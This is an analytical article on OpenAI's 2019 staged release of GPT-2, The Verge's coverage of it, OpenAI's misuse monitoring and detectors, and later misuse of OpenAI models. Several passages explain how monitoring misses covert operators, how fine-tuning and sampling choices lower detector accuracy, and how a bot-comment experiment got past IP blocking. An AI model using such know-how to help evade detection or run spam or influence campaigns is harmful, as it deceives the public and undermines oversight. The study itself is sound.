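# The Verge on OpenAI's full release of GPT-2 in November 2019, and the evidence on its misuse

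## What The Verge reported in November 2019, and the release behind it

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a given text by predicting the next word. The research lab OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation, spam and abuse. OpenAI published increasingly large versions over the next nine months, then released the full version on 5 November 2019 with a blog post in which it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Two days later, James Vincent covered the release for the technology news site The Verge in *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

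### What GPT-2 does, and what OpenAI feared

Given some text, GPT-2 assigns a probability to each word that could come next. A sampling method, which is a rule for choosing among those probabilities, picks one word, and the program adds it to the text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page of prose. OpenAI trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Its February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), explains that to keep out junk, the lab used only pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least three points of approval there. Training adjusts numbers inside the model called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

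GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word, but it gained some skill at answering questions, summarising and even translating, because web text contains examples of all three. The worry concerned its simpler ability to write a news story from a headline. On the day of the announcement, Vincent (2019) wrote in *OpenAI’s New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* that these stories came "complete with fake quotations and statistics". A false headline works as well as a true one, because a model can predict the next word without distinguishing true stories from false ones.

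OpenAI named four kinds of misuse, meaning deliberate harmful use: misleading news articles, impersonation of others online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). People already did all of these by hand, but the lab expected the cost to fall. It also pointed to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, as a way to steer the output. Its example was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which wrote reviews for a chosen star rating and product category.

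OpenAI said that about half the model's samples were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but acknowledged that the model could do badly on technical subjects. It also said the model repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

In February OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the training text, the training code and the weights of the larger ones. Anyone who has the weights, the file of trained parameters, can run and alter the model, and nobody can take the file back once it is released. For this reason Miles Brundage, then a research scientist at OpenAI, described full release as "irreversible" when Vincent (2019) interviewed him later that month. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many would do so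 at first and to gain time for discussion.

### Four releases in nine months

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a first analysis of how detectable the outputs were |
| August | 774 million | First version of a long report, a template contract for sharing models with research partners |
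| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector (a program that classifies text as human-written or machine-written), an updated report |

Older accounts list the two smallest models as having 117 million and 345 million parameters. These are the same models, but OpenAI later noted in its code repository that its original counts were wrong.

People now usually call this sequence a staged release, which means publishing smaller versions of a model first and studying the risks before publishing larger ones. OpenAI did not describe it that way in February. It gave no schedule and did not promise to release larger versions, but said it would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. OpenAI introduced the term in May, in an update to the same post, and defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". By August OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but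 said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, might change the plan.

By November, OpenAI was describing staged release as though it had been the plan from the start. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the lab's updated report, presents February's decision as the adoption of a staged release, and OpenAI's November post referred to "our original staged release plan". Some people at the lab may have had such a plan in February, but they did not publish it, and a reader of the February post had no reason to expect the full model by the end of the year.

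In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a model the lab "initially didn't release". Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected that the lab had released it incrementally, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Documents from 2019 support both descriptions, since OpenAI withheld the larger models in February and released them in stages from May.

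### The headline, and the words "too dangerous"

Vincent's November headline was that OpenAI had published a text generator "it said was too dangerous to share". The subheading quoted the lab's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That quotation is exact, but the headline attributes to OpenAI a judgement that the lab had not put in writing.

In February, OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the trained model because of its "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The words "too dangerous" do not appear in that post, its May update, or the August and November posts.

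They do occur in early press coverage. On 15 February The Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). That phrase stuck, although not every headline used it. Vincent's own February headline described the model as writing, translating and slandering, and the headline of MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) named a risk without giving a verdict.

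OpenAI was partly responsible for this. It had briefed selected journalists under embargo in an email split between GPT-2 and the ethics of releasing such models in general, and The Next Web blamed that mixture for much of the confusion. According to the same account, OpenAI's position was that it did not know whether the model was dangerous or safe. Speaking to Vincent in February, Brundage asked readers to "distinguish what we said from what others said". He also conceded that the lab should have separated GPT-2's abilities more clearly from the risks of a broader class of systems.

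The headline is defensible as a loose paraphrase, since a lab that withholds a model for fear of abuse has, in a sense, judged it too risky to share for now. But it presents an uncertain and openly provisional decision as a firm finding, which makes the November release look like a bigger reversal than it was.

### The body of the article

Vincent's text was more careful than the headline. He attributed OpenAI's February decision to fear of "fake news, spam, and disinformation", a fair if shortened version of the lab's list. He also noted that OpenAI had since released smaller versions and that others had replicated the work.

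The article's description of the model is also accurate. Vincent credited GPT-2 with "eerily cogent writing" that could give an appearance of intelligence, and told readers to try it on a public website, TalkToTransformer.com. With longer use, he wrote, it became clear that the model lost track of characters' names and attributes in a story and wandered off the subject in a news article. OpenAI had reported the same wandering in February. If anything, Vincent had become more impressed since then. In his February article, written when OpenAI had given The Verge temporary access to the model, he had found the output "usually easily identifiable as non-human".

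The middle of the article discusses AI researchers' duty to limit the harm their work can do. Its example in favour of caution was deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body, which people had used to make pornography of others without their consent. Vincent also reported that many experts thought withholding the model had hindered research into defences and caused needless alarm. He quoted one of them, Delip Rao, a specialist in text generation: "I don't think [OpenAI] spent enough time proving it was actually dangerous."

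Rao had said this in February, as The Verge noted, and was criticising the original announcement, not the nine months of study that followed. Gizmodo reused the quotation the same week as The Verge's November article but said only that Rao "told the Verge" this, so a reader could easily take it for a comment on the full release. Vincent left out Rao's reasons, which he had printed in February. Rao had argued that people who spread false news mostly copy and paste, so a lack of good prose seldom holds them back, and that spam filters check signals such as the sender's internet address as well as the text.

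The Verge also covered the findings in OpenAI's November post, reporting that "third-party research" had shown GPT-2 could help generate synthetic propaganda for extreme ideological positions. The research came from a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. "Third-party" makes the work sound more independent than it was, since OpenAI called the centre a partner and three of the centre's staff are among the co-authors of OpenAI's own report.

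Vincent correctly reported that OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, and that the lab thought this too low for a detector working alone. OpenAI wanted to combine it with human judgement, public education and metadata (information about a message other than its text, such as the account that posted it). Of these three, the article mentioned only human judgement. Vincent himself added that moderation of images and videos also relies on people to check what software flags.

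The Verge paraphrased OpenAI most loosely on spam. It reported that OpenAI admitted its fears of a flood of coherent spam, "overwhelming online information systems like social media", had not yet come to pass. The November post does not mention such a flood. The image is closer to something Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had told Vincent in February, when he imagined people poisoning online discourse "by filling it with coherent nonsense". The post made the narrower claim that OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone had written code or documentation for the purpose, or had carried it out. The Verge reported this lack of evidence as an admission that the misuse had not happened.

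### What the article left out

OpenAI set out five findings in the November post:

1. People find GPT-2's text convincing.
2. People can fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse.
3. Detecting its text is hard.
4. The lab had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.
5. The field needs standards for studying bias in language models.

Vincent covered the middle three. He left out the first, which drew on a survey by researchers at Cornell University, and the last, on bias. Readers in the survey found the full model's text credible, but only slightly more so than text from the 774-million-parameter version already in circulation. OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason for being more inclined to publish. Gizmodo, working from the same post, did mention that people found the output convincing. OpenAI had also probed the model for gender, racial and religious bias, and described its probes as incomplete.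 In February, the lab had listed "biased" language among the things it feared people would generate at scale.

The article also omits OpenAI's stated purpose. Vincent wrote in a single sentence that the lab had seen no strong evidence of misuse and had released the model in full, which suggests that the first caused the second. It was only one of the reasons. Solaiman and colleagues listed "minimal evidence of planned misuse" among the things that gave them confidence to publish, along with the useful applications people had found for the smaller models and the research on detection and bias. In the November post, OpenAI also said that others had released larger language models since August, and that it had kept to its plan in order to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". By the time of the August release, the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 of 8.3 billion parameters,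 more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest. This context makes the November release look more like the completion of a planned exercise than the lifting of a ban.

Vincent reported the finding but left out a caveat from the same paragraph of OpenAI's November post, and this omission matters most for judging how far to trust the article's subheading. OpenAI wrote, "We acknowledge that we cannot be aware of all threats", and added that motivated actors could build such models without waiting for anyone to release one.

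## Monitoring for misuse: what OpenAI looked at and what it could not see

OpenAI could not directly see how people used the versions of GPT-2 it published, because the copies ran on users' own computers and OpenAI received neither the prompts nor the output. It therefore looked for misuse mainly by reading what people wrote in public about their intentions.

### What OpenAI watched, and whom it had in mind

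OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They also talked to security experts, AI researchers and policymakers in defence and intelligence, and drew on proofs of concept such as a partner's experiment with extremist propaganda. Solaiman and colleagues explained that people often coordinate abuse on forums, so public discussion there could be an early sign of private work. Their account does not list the forums or count the posts, which makes it hard for an outsider to check. Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google (2020) called the findings "mostly qualitative and high-level in nature" in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*.

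OpenAI sorted potential attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little of either, who might act out of ideology or curiosity. OpenAI's example was the trolls who targeted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. They sent it offensive messages until it produced offensive tweets, and Microsoft withdrew it. GPT-2 does not learn from its users in this way, but a troll could still steer it towards abuse with an opening passage.

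The people OpenAI found discussing misuse of GPT-2 showed little understanding of machine learning. The lab attributed their interest to the press coverage in February and found that the discussion had declined by the time of the release in mid-May. It found a small number of explicit public plans for misuse, but reported no indication, in follow-up monitoring, that the people discussing misuse had the "resources, capabilities, or plans" to act. These two findings are consistent only if the plans came to nothing, which OpenAI did not state explicitly.

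The middle tier consisted of people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a spambot for forums. Programmers had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord, and had shared their code openly. Their tools had harmless uses, but malicious groups also organise on those sites. OpenAI found no clear sharing of malicious code and thought the immediate risk minimal, because turning such tools into a finished application takes time. Language models also still needed a good deal of human oversight to write convincing template messages consistently. OpenAI expected that difficulty to encourage someone to build an easy public service for generating text at scale, which unskilled people could abuse.

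The top group was advanced persistent threats, the security field's name for skilled, well-funded attackers with long-term aims, often backed by a state. OpenAI considered them the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. It could barely observe them and said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them, which it thought governments and specialist companies were better equipped to do. It disclosed that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but not which governments or for what purpose. The experiments could have been defensive.

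### Four wordings of the finding

OpenAI summarised the results in four ways, and they do not mean the same thing.

| Wording | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| "no strong evidence of misuse so far" | OpenAI, November post |
| "minimal evidence of misuse so far" | Solaiman and colleagues, overview |
| "minimal evidence of planned misuse" | Solaiman and colleagues, conclusion |
| "little evidence of large-scale misuse" | Solaiman and colleagues, conclusion |

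Solaiman and colleagues reported no direct misuse in public forums, and in the November post OpenAI said that it had seen no instances of misuse. Without these more detailed statements, a reader could take either of the wordings that mention plain "misuse" to mean that OpenAI had found a little.

The method best supports the wording about planned misuse, because staff read statements of intent and found few explicit plans. It could not support the wording about large-scale misuse. A big spam campaign would show up in mail filters and in the moderation records of social media companies, but its sender would have no need to mention it on a forum. The monitoring shows, at most, that OpenAI found minimal evidence of planned misuse in the public forums it watched. The Verge's subheading used the much broader wording from the November post.

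### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Finding no misuse is evidence that none occurred only to the extent that the monitoring would have detected it. Suppose someone initially puts the probability of misuse at p, and the monitoring would detect any misuse with probability d. If the monitoring never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability of misuse becomes p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

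If the probability of misuse is 50% before a search, finding nothing lowers it to about 9% when the search had a 90% chance of detecting misuse, and only to about 47% when the chance was 10%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the chance of detection for OpenAI's monitoring, but it must have differed greatly between the tiers.

OpenAI's monitoring was most informative about low-skilled people who organise in public, who are fairly easy to overhear but the least able to do serious harm. The decline in their discussions is real evidence that interest had faded, and OpenAI reasonably concluded that the threat from them was less immediate than it had thought. But someone writing fake reviews alone would have had no reason to announce it. Toolmakers are harder to judge, because only those who want customers or collaborators have to advertise. A state agency would hardly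 discuss its plans on a public forum, so the monitoring had almost no chance of detecting advanced persistent threats, and finding no sign of them was almost no evidence that they were absent. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that their findings did not rule out misuse by such actors.

OpenAI reported its finding before it had published the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it had mostly observed the public response to smaller versions, the largest of which had been available only since August. Other people had comparable models by then. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and a group at Brown University had published its own version. But OpenAI could still only extrapolate from the little apparent misuse in the preceding months to what people would do with its full model.

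### What people did with GPT-2

An experiment just before the November post gives some idea of how much OpenAI could miss. The US government was inviting public comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Max Weiss fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on comments from 21 earlier consultations about similar plans and generated 179,034 new ones. He read about 2,000 of them, kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant, and had a program submit these from an old laptop between 26 and 30 October 2019.

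The website accepted 897 comments before it started blocking the laptop's address. The program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. By the end, GPT-2 had written 55.3% of the 1,810 comments in the consultation. Weiss also asked 108 people to tell the GPT-2 comments from the others, after each had passed a test with more obvious examples. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. Weiss had discarded about half of the comments he read, so the result applies to GPT-2 comments that a person had screened.

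Weiss's project was a demonstration. He tagged his comments so that officials could identify them, and he withdrew them afterwards. The 21-year-old student wanted to alert federal agencies to the weakness, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020). But his skills and equipment matched OpenAI's middle tier, and he had no need to discuss the project on a forum. Someone with worse intentions could have done the same that week, and OpenAI could still have written in good faith on 5 November that it had seen no misuse.

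Flooding a consultation did not require a language model either. Weiss noted that in 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. Analysts traced more than 21 million of them to simple programs that swapped synonyms in a template. The repeated phrasing made those comments detectable, and GPT-2 removed that clue by making each comment different.

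*TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020) collected tweets from 23 bots that imitated real people's Twitter accounts. Ten of the bots used GPT-2 and accounted for 3,711 tweets. The researchers wrote that there was "still no misuse episode" involving such texts on social media. However, they had found the bots by looking for accounts that openly mentioned automated text generation in their profiles or in related code. Their search, much like OpenAI's, would therefore have missed covert operators.

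Kafkai, a paid writing service, came closer to the kind of product OpenAI expected from toolmakers. Its maker, Dejan Murko, announced on the website Product Hunt that his company had begun experimenting after GPT-2's release, with search-engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank highly in search results) in mind. He promised "cheap and unique content fast". *Deepfake Text Detection* (2022) reports that, according to Kafkai, the service used OpenAI models, including GPT-2, fine-tuned on millions of articles. The paper warns that people could use such services to write fake reviews or manipulate search rankings. Selling cheap marketing copy is not misuse in itself, though it can become web spam.

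Bahri and colleagues looked for generated text directly by running the detector OpenAI had released on 500 million web pages. They found a jump in the share of low-quality pages at the beginning of 2019 and suggested better text generation as one possible explanation. GPT-2 is an unlikely cause, since OpenAI did not release even the smallest version until mid-February. When they read the pages with the highest scores, the researchers found machine translations, sites selling student essays, strings of search keywords and pornographic filler.

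The same difficulty arises in science. *Tortured phrases* (2021) examined papers with strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, and reported suspiciously high detector scores for some abstracts. But when its authors put French texts through a translation program, the detector labelled the English results as fake too. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) reported clusters of high scores among 140,000 abstracts run through the detector. These findings are grounds for suspicion about the papers, but they do not show that anyone used GPT-2.

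None of these studies documents a spam or influence campaign that used GPT-2. This is modest reassurance at best, because nobody could have traced the text from a competent campaign to a particular model.

### What OpenAI saw through its own service

In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through an API, which lets customers send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get its output back. OpenAI did not release the weights, so it could review how people used the model and cut them off, which it could not do with GPT-2. Seven months after GPT-2's full release, OpenAI had also built the sort of public text-generating service that Solaiman and colleagues had expected others to create, though with controls.

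OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. It had designed its rules and detection tools around the abuse it expected, such as misleading political content. The misuse it found was much more varied, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

The mismatch is unlikely to come from where OpenAI looked, because it had initially looked hardest for political manipulation. It may partly reflect who signed up. OpenAI had kept a waiting list until shortly before, and a careful propagandist could download GPT-2 for free and had good reason to avoid a company that reviewed its customers' activity. OpenAI published no breakdown of the cases, so outsiders cannot tell how rare influence operations were. The surprise was also partly a matter of emphasis, since OpenAI had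 already listed both spam and abusive posts among its fears in February 2019.

OpenAI also changed its mind about which texts were most dangerous. In 2019 the alarming examples had been full-length news stories. OpenAI at first limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations. The company came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

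OpenAI could miss abuse even on a service it ran itself. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes how spammers used a later model, GPT-4o mini, to write individual messages promoting shady search-optimisation services, and sent them to 80,000 websites. This was the cheap, high-volume spam that people had discussed on forums in 2019. It went unnoticed for four months, and OpenAI closed the account only after security researchers at SentinelLabs reported it.

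OpenAI now monitors ChatGPT with automated systems and human reviewers, and looks more for patterns of behaviour than for single exchanges, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI announced bans on romance scammers, people posing as law firms, and accounts behind a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

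OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described two covert propaganda campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. In 2019, OpenAI had been unable to observe actors of this sort. Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reported that some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. Iranian operators pitched articles under the names of seven invented journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The Iranians also generated batches of social media comments, the use closest to what OpenAI had feared from GPT-2, but these drew few likes,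 views or replies. OpenAI said both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI therefore saw only part of the campaign. The reports still exposed activities that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

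OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators had to hide their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country. If they had run GPT-2 on their own machines, they would not have needed to hide, and OpenAI would have had no prompts to read or accounts to close.

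## Experiments on persuasion, propaganda and detection

OpenAI could not watch people use GPT-2, but it gave four research partners early access so they could test the model before it was published. Two of these partners wrote appendices to the November report by Solaiman and colleagues. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch asked readers how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether the model could imitate extremist writing. OpenAI also built and tested its own detectors.

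### How credible readers found the stories

Kreps and McCain recruited 200 readers for each of the three largest models through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all continuing the same opening sentence from a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar clutter, but nobody picked out the better stories. Each reader saw one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a credibility score between 1 and 10.

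| Model | Mean credibility score | Rise over the next smaller model | Rise over 355M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | – | – |
| 774M | 6.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 0.19 | 0.84 |

The full model's score averages just under 3 out of 4 per question. Many readers said they could not follow the story's logic. One complained that a story from the 355M model described two nuclear wars between the US and North Korea. Some suspected "fake news", but none suggested that a machine had written the story they read.

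Readers who noticed mistakes or missing sources often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The models differed more in accuracy than in believability, but believability mattered more to readers. Solaiman and colleagues thought this helped explain why the scores were so close.

Kreps and McCain had already tested hand-picked stories that summer, choosing the three or four most readable of every 20. Readers found these stories credible about 66% of the time when they came from the 355M model and around 75% of the time when they came from the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the real article. In its August post, OpenAI cited a group of readers, 72% of whom found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for the New York Times.

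Hand-picked stories show what a propagandist with a little patience could achieve, while the later survey came closer to automated spam. Hand-picking also hid differences between the models. In the August version of their report, Solaiman and colleagues said the 774M model occasionally beat the 1.5B model on quality. They corrected this in a November footnote, saying the larger model was generally better.

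### A small step as a reason to publish

The 0.19 gap that made OpenAI more inclined to publish was not statistically significant, but the two models may still have differed in how convincing they were. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers.

If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (an illustrative figure), 200 readers per model would give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −0.2 to 0.6. The last step could then be nearly as large as the one before it. With that spread, detecting a true gap of 0.19 four times out of five would take about 1,700 readers per model.

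The models also differed at the top of the scale, which the averages don't show. 38 readers gave the full model's stories a score of 9 or 10, compared with 28 for the 774M model's. These counts are also small, but they matter because anyone who selects the best output cares more about the best stories than the average one.

Kreps and McCain tested the models one after another, starting with the smallest, instead of assigning readers to models at random. A change in the news about North Korea, or in who was taking surveys that day, could therefore have affected the comparison. The models also generated every story from a single sentence on one subject, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would compare on health rumours or product reviews.

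A lab that follows OpenAI's reasoning and compares each model only with the last one it published can approve any number of small increases without considering their total. Five increases of 0.19 would add up to 0.95, more than the whole rise from the 355M model to the full model.

By November the 774M model was already public, so withholding the larger one could prevent only the extra harm that the larger one made possible. Later writers on AI releases call this the marginal risk. It was a sensible basis for OpenAI's decision that month, but OpenAI had set the baseline itself by publishing the 774M model in August. Judging the staged release as a whole therefore requires adding up the marginal risk of each step.

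The October survey found a significant rise in credibility between the 355M and 774M models, but OpenAI had already released the 774M model in August. In the post announcing that release, OpenAI said that the hand-picked results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". Neither that post nor the November one specified a credibility score that would have led OpenAI to hold a model back.

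### Whether credible stories change minds

A year after the full release, Kreps, McCain and Brundage, in *All the News That’s Fit to Fabricate*, reported an experiment that measured both whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible and whether the stories changed their opinions. GPT-2 wrote its own versions of stories from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the right-leaning Fox News and the Associated Press. Readers saw an original story, a GPT-2 version, or a GPT-2 version with a disclaimer about its origin, then rated the story's credibility and answered questions about immigration.

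Democrats found the original Huffington Post story most credible and Republicans the Fox News one, even though the researchers had not labelled the outlets. The disclaimer lowered Democrats' trust in the Huffington Post version but not in the Fox News version, which they already distrusted. Republicans readily believed that the Huffington Post story was synthetic. None of the stories changed readers' attitudes to immigration.

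This is better support for publishing GPT-2 than a gap of 0.19 on a credibility scale, though it appeared too late to justify the release publicly in 2019. It is still limited evidence about propaganda, because real campaigns repeat their messages and may try to inflame supporters instead of converting opponents. Kreps and colleagues suggested testing material tailored to particular groups. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) discloses that Brundage worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had also provided the early access to GPT-2, while Kreps paid for the study from her own research funds.

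### Imitating extremist propaganda

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2, one each on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. They generated about 50 connected passages with each version, along with some shorter samples. To check whether a model had picked up its ideology, they looked for the words most distinctive of its output. They also ran programs that group texts by topic, to see whether the passages separated by ideology.

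Both checks mostly gave the expected result. The distinctive words matched the ideologies and the passages formed fairly clear groups, although one program's word list for right-wing extremism was hard to recognise. Some passages contradicted themselves. Where an extremist writer had set out an opponent's case to rebut it, the model's text could support that case for a few lines before returning to the original position.

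The experiment shows that people with some programming skill and a collection of texts could make GPT-2 write in the vocabulary of an extremist movement. But vocabulary is a weak test of propaganda, because a passage can use the right words without making an argument. The experiment is also not evidence that extremists used GPT-2 this way. OpenAI wrote that "extremist groups can use GPT‑2 for misuse", but it was researchers who had done so, and OpenAI's forum monitoring had found no group doing the same.

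The centre also did not measure the effect on readers. It planned to ask both extremism experts and ordinary readers to tell real passages from synthetic ones. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the centre had "confirmed" that fine-tuning on narrow material tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human, but the centre's appendix contains no test with readers that would support this.

The researchers also tried detecting the passages with Grover, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that writes fake news and can also detect it. Grover did much worse on text from the fine-tuned models than on ordinary GPT-2 output. Its makers had warned that it might do poorly on text from unfamiliar models, though it improved quickly when given some examples.

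Grover labelled nearly all the human texts correctly, and the centre saw a practical use for this. If a detector that hardly ever flags human writing flags even 1% or 2% of the texts from one network of accounts, experts have reason to suspect a language model. This reasoning holds only if the false alarm rate is well below 1%. Suppose the detector flags 15 of a network's 1,000 texts. One would expect one false flag at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which would make 15 strong evidence of a language model, but ten at a rate of 1%, which would make 15 weak evidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 human texts without a single error, and the centre described its own sample as small.

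### OpenAI's detector

In May OpenAI published a simple detector based on the frequencies of words and word pairs. When GPT-2 sampled from its whole vocabulary, the detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest; guessing would score 50%. For the November release OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa as a new detector. RoBERTa is a language model that uses the words on both sides of each position, while GPT-2 uses only the words before it. This makes RoBERTa less suited to writing text but helps it classify finished text.

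In the November post, OpenAI called the new detector's 95% figure a detection rate, but Solaiman and colleagues describe it as accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector labelled correctly. They tested the detector on 5,000 web texts and 5,000 GPT-2 texts, each about 350 words long.

Detection accuracy depended heavily on the sampling method. In top-k sampling, the model chooses each word from a fixed number of the most likely ones, such as 40. Nucleus sampling uses just enough of the most likely words to reach a chosen total probability, so the number varies. A detector trained on the full model's top-40 text identified other top-40 text about 99% of the time, but it did no better than guessing on text sampled from the model's whole vocabulary. A detector trained on nucleus samples was 94% to 96% accurate on the full model's text under all three sampling methods.

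Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ippolito and others in which readers found top-k text the hardest to recognise as machine-written, while OpenAI's detectors had the most difficulty with nucleus samples. A propagandist who chose top-k sampling to fool readers would therefore make the text easier for software to detect, at least if the detector had been trained for the purpose.

Short texts were harder to classify than long ones, and accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 words, which is longer than most social media posts. Fine-tuning could also help an attacker evade detection. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier, simpler detector fell to 76%. The RoBERTa detector handled such text better when trained on a mixture of sampling methods, but Solaiman and colleagues give no accuracy figure for this. The University of Texas at Austin, one of OpenAI's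 partners, was studying how fine-tuning affects detection, but the November report has no appendix with its findings.

### Why 95% was too low

The 95% accuracy was measured on a test in which half of the texts were synthetic. In most real settings, certainly in 2019, that share would have been far lower, so a larger share of the flagged texts would have been human. If 1,000 of 100,000 texts were synthetic and the detector misclassified 5% of each kind, it would correctly flag 950 synthetic texts and wrongly flag 4,950 human ones. Only about 16% of the flagged texts would then be synthetic.

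| Error rate on both kinds of text | Synthetic texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | about 10 | 99% |

In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate (the last two rows). By that standard, the error rate of its November detector was at least 50 times too high, so OpenAI was right to say that the detector could not work alone.

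The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI wanted to combine the detector with metadata. If an account's posting times and internet address already suggest a 30% chance that its texts are synthetic, a flag from the 95% detector raises that to about 89%. A platform could act on such a flag, or at least have someone review the account, whereas flags from a scan of everything its users wrote would be too unreliable to act on.

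### Recognising synthetic text in 2025 and 2026

The Cornell readers must have had little practice with text from language models, and practice matters a great deal. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to judge articles, half of which were written by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The four who rarely or never used such models for writing felt quite confident, but they caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones.

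The five frequent users judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on one. Their individual reliability varied. One caught only a sixth of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none after the researchers instructed the model to write more like a person. Russell and colleagues had recruited most of the group for their resemblance to an early top performer, so the result shows what skilled readers can do but doesn't indicate how common such readers are.

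In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded from a study of 1,054 participants that people cannot distinguish machine-written news from human-written news. Their evidence is weak because about 98% of the texts were machine-written, leaving few human-written ones for comparison. The reported figures are also inconsistent. If each participant had judged at least five texts, there would be over 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318.

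Detection software has improved more clearly. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose maker employs one of the researchers, each caught 97% of the fully synthetic texts. Among 9,687 human documents in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. At Gemini's error rates, if 1% of documents were synthetic, about 99% of its flags would be correct.

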